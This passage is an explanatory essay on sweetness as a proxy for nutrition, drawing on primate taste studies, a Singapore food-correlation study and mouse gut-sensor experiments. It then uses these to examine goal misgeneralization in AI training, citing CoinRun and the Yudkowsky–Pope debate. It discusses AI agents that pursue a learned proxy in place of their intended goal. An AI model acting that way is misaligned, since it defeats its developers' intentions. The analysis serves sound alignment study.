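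Gorillas seem less sensitive to sugar than other great apes. According to *A comparison of taste thresholds for sweet and astringent-tasting compounds* (2003), they began to respond to fructose at 70 to 80 millimoles per litre, compared with 40 to 50 for chimpanzees and 10 to 20 for orangutans. Nobody has shown that the mutations in T1R3 cause this. If they do, they may have spread for reasons unconnected with brazzein, or they may be a defence against brazzein that also makes gorillas less sensitive to sugar.

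### What sweetness indicates in modern food

People can still use sweetness to find sugar, at least in solid food. Teo, Tso and colleagues (2021), in *Taste of Modern Diets*, examined 263 foods and drinks that are common in Singapore. A trained panel had rated most of them, or similar products, for sweetness and other tastes on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with the nutrients in 100 g of each item. For the solid foods, the correlations were:

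| Foods | Number | Sweetness and simple sugars | Sweetness and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 69 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Processed | 72 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Ultra-processed | 48 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| All | 189 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

"Processed" here means foods that combine fresh ingredients with salt, sugar or fat. In this collection, they are mostly savoury dishes. "Ultra-processed" means industrial products with ingredients that home cooks don't use.

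With drinks included, the correlation between sweetness and sugar was 0.72 for unprocessed items but only 0.42 for ultra-processed ones. Teo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have weakened the link by replacing sugar with sweeteners. Most of the weakening seems to come from drinks, since the ultra-processed correlation rises to 0.68 without them. The correlation is also low for processed foods, but probably because their sugar content, which averages only 1.8 g per 100 g, varies too little to correlate strongly with sweetness.

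Sweetness is a surprisingly poor guide to energy. Across all solid foods, its correlation with energy is 0.29, compared with 0.44 for the sensation of fat. Sweetness therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in energy across these foods, and for almost none in unprocessed foods. Teo and colleagues cite earlier studies of American, Australian and Malaysian diets that also found no positive association between sweetness and energy.

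Sweetness may have been a useful sign of energy before industrial food, even if the two correlate only weakly across Singapore's unprocessed foods. Those are not the foods early foragers ate, and a correlation across a whole diet may be the wrong measure. A forager often has to choose between two fruits on the same tree, and the sweeter one is usually riper and has more sugar. Meat and nuts supply plenty of energy without tasting sweet, which lowers the correlation across all foods but doesn't make sweetness less useful for choosing fruit.

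Foragers could also weigh a plant's sweetness against its bitterness, which often indicates toxins. This balance may be a better guide to the plant's value than sweetness alone.

### A second check in the gut

Animals detect sugar after they swallow it, as well as by taste. Mice without working sweet taste receptors still come to prefer sugar. Mice with normal taste learn to tell sugar from sweeteners, even though both taste sweet.

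In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to cells in the lining of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. These cells respond to the gut's contents and signal the brain through the vagus nerve. The researchers bred mice in which green light switches these cells off, and implanted a flexible optical fibre to deliver the light. They then gave the mice an hour to drink from two bottles, one with table sugar and one with sucralose.

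Under the same light, ordinary mice took 90.8% of their drink from the sugar bottle, while mice with the cells switched off took 58.9%, close to an even split. The mice with the cells switched off drank about as much in total, and their preference for sugar returned when the light was off. In a separate test, the researchers used light to activate the cells whenever a mouse drank sucralose, and the mice drank more of it.

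In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2022) separated the immediate attraction to sugar from the preference that develops later. They silenced a group of neurons in the vagus nerve and offered mice sugar and a sweetener for 48 hours. Ordinary mice developed a strong preference for the sugar. The treated mice did not, although they were still attracted to sugar when they first tasted it. The taste makes a mouse start drinking, and the gut signal affects which bottle it chooses after it has drunk from both.

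The two teams disagree about which chemical carries the signal. Buchanan and colleagues identify glutamate, because blocking it in the duodenum cut the preference for sugar from 82.4% to 44.0%, while blocking the gut hormone CCK had no effect. Li and colleagues identify CCK, because blocking it abolished the relevant neurons' response to sugar, while blocking glutamate did not. Buchanan's result comes from a one-hour choice by only four mice that already preferred sugar, and Li's comes from nerve cell recordings, so neither experiment directly repeats the other. Both results support a gut signal that helps mice distinguish sugar from sweetener.

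Because of this second check, "eat what tastes sweet" is too simple a description of what selection produced. A mouse uses sweetness as a quick first guess, then adjusts its preference according to what reaches the gut. This is similar to monitoring a deployed model and retraining it on the results.

The gut signal that checks sweetness is itself only a proxy for energy. Buchanan and colleagues found that the vagus nerve responded to a modified glucose that enters the gut's cells but that the body can't use as fuel. It did not respond to fructose, which the body can use. The modified glucose thus triggers the gut signal without supplying energy, just as sucralose triggers sweet taste. The cells apparently detect glucose and similar molecules as they pass through a particular transporter. Li and colleagues also found that mice came to prefer fat to sugar when both drinks supplied the same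 number of calories.

Most of this evidence comes from animals, and Kowalczyk and Tworowska warn against assuming that the same mechanisms determine what children choose. One trial gave 203 children a daily drink containing either sugar or sweeteners for 18 months. Those given sugar liked and wanted their drink slightly more, as we would expect if a gut signal affected their preference, but a small difference in flavour could also explain this. The two groups did not differ significantly in how full the drinks made them feel.

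### Before saccharin

Chemists discovered saccharin in 1879. The three versions of the deployment criterion differ on whether the link between sweetness and sugar was already spurious in 1878.

If a correlation is spurious when it actually fails in deployment, then whether the link between sweetness and nutrition is spurious depends on whose meals count as deployment. For a Londoner who died in 1878, nearly everything sweet contained sugar, so the link was not spurious. It would have been spurious for a baby born that year who later spent decades putting saccharin in her tea, even though she had the same kind of tongue and the same inherited liking for sweetness. If deployment means everything that humans have eaten since 1878, the link was spurious for the species before anyone had made saccharin.

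Natural selection has no expectations, so the expected-failure version of the test can apply to people but not to selection itself. A chemist in 1878 would have known that lead acetate, once called sugar of lead, is sweet and poisonous, which gave him some reason to expect that other sweet substances without sugar would turn up. A grocer might have had no such reason, in which case the link between sweetness and nutrition was not spurious for him.

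If a correlation counts as spurious whenever it could fail in deployment, then whether the link between sweetness and nutrition was spurious depends on what the deployment set includes. The sweetness receptor has always been able to respond to molecules other than sugar, so the link was spurious even for the first animal with the receptor if the set includes every substance that someone might put in food. It may not have been spurious if the set includes only the plants within a forager's reach, unless one of them was *Pentadiplandra brazzeana*, whose berries contain a protein that tastes sweet.

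All three answers depend on the target being sugar. If the target is health, the discovery of saccharin in 1879 is the wrong event to consider, because cheap sugar had started to change the value of sweetness as a sign of health well before then.

The example supports the permission claim better than any one definition of "spurious". Sweetness does not cause food to be nutritious, but relying on it helped animals for millions of years because sweet foods were usually nutritious where they lived. However, no one could have predicted from that success what would happen once people learned to make sucralose.

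### Evolution as an analogy for training

Yudkowsky and Soares use human tastes as a warning about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Robin Hanson paraphrases them in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing how selection or training produced a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. They argue that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, and that developers likewise cannot predict what an AI will want long after training it.

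Ice cream and sucralose illustrate different failures. Ice cream contains sugar and fat, which the tongue and the gut both detect correctly, but it supplies them in surplus. Somebody who knew that our ancestors liked sugar and fat could have guessed that people would enjoy the two together, though probably not that they would want them frozen. Sucralose is the better example of a proxy that no longer indicates its target. People often choose it because it has no calories, using their intelligence to get the taste while avoiding what the taste used to indicate. That would have been much harder to predict from the diet of early humans.

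Yudkowsky has made the same argument about evolution and training more generally. Evolution is his main example of what happens when a simple process of gradual improvement shapes a mind's goals. Selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but people do not try to maximize copies of their genes. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope replies that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not tie their rewards to it. He argues that modern AI systems, by contrast, encounter human values directly during training and can form a concept of them.

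The sweetness example cannot test Pope's reply, because our ancestors had no concept of calories when the liking for sweetness evolved. People who learn about calories today usually still like sweet food, but they learned about them too late to affect what selection produced. CoinRun is closer to a test, because the coin was visible in training and the agent still learned to go right. Having the target in view is therefore not enough to ensure that an agent learns to pursue it. However, that agent was a small program with no general understanding of coins or goals, and a system that understands much more might learn differently.

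Other critics deny that evolution was optimizing for genetic fitness. They argue that selection favours particular traits, and that the favoured traits change with the surroundings. The peppered moth is the standard example. Pale moths were common in England until soot darkened the cities. Dark moths then had the advantage because birds overlooked them, and pale moths recovered when the air became cleaner.

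On this view, fitness is a measure of selection rather than a goal that guides it. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all 50 pale ones breed but only 25 of the 50 dark ones, and each moth that breeds leaves two offspring. Pale moths then average two offspring and dark moths one. The breeder was selecting for colour, and these averages measure how strongly. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

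If selection favoured a liking for sweetness, then people who enjoy sucralose have the trait it favoured, and nothing has gone wrong. The critics add that developers can keep the same training goal, whereas selection kept changing what it favoured. They see this as a reason to expect an AI's goals to be more reliable than ours.

One reply is that "leaves more descendants" describes what pale moths and dark moths had in common when each was spreading. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs different moves against different opponents, and we still say that its training rewards winning. A more modest reply, which needs no claim about evolution's goal, is that a liking spread because of its effects and has lasted while those effects have changed. This shows that a learned preference can persist after it stops being useful, but not how often this happens or how far the results will stray.

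Whether the correlation between sweetness and nutrition is spurious depends on what the goal was, as with the agent that chose a yellow star over a red gem. That agent's developers could have told us what they intended, but evolution has no developers. We can therefore use the deployment criterion to check whether sweetness still indicates sugar, energy or reproductive success, but no observation will show which of these was "the" target.

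Developers usually train a model and then release it, but evolution has no separate deployment stage. Natural selection never stops, so each generation is tested and shaped at the same time. Wooding notes that many carnivores, which gain little from detecting sugar, have only a broken version of one of the genes for the sweet receptor. Once detecting sweetness stopped being useful to them, selection no longer preserved the gene, and it decayed.

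Still, selection can be slow enough to make the distinction useful in practice. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a variant that removes the liking for sweetness, and carriers leave 1% more descendants than other people. The odds of carrying it then rise by 1% per generation. At 25 years per generation, about six generations have passed since 1879, so the share of carriers would have risen from 0.1% to 0.106%. The variant would take almost 700 generations, or about 17,000 years, to reach half the population. Sweeteners arrived so quickly by comparison that treating the foods before and after them as two separate distributions is a reasonable approximation.

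A related objection is that if the learner is a person's brain and the training is that person's own life, the sweet tooth is an example of a badly chosen reward rather than goal misgeneralization. A person who loves ice cream has eaten it before and enjoyed it, so ice cream is in the training data, and the brain has correctly learned to seek something that its inborn reward system rewards. Any fault lies in that reward system. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward stays with the coin and the agent runs past it.

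If we treat evolution as the training process, then the reward system is a product of training, and a liking for sweetness is a learned proxy for nutrition. Describing sweetness as a badly chosen reward is also consistent, but it suggests a different remedy. A developer should correct a badly chosen reward, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward needs training cases where the proxy and the target differ.

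Developers can add such cases to training by scattering the coins in some of the levels. Natural selection could not add them in advance, and our ancestors' food contained few substances that were sweet without being nutritious. If repeated exposure to the plant's misleadingly sweet fruit did cause gorillas to lose the ability to taste brazzein, that would be a natural example of the same remedy. An experiment that offered gorillas the protein would show whether they lost the ability, but not why.
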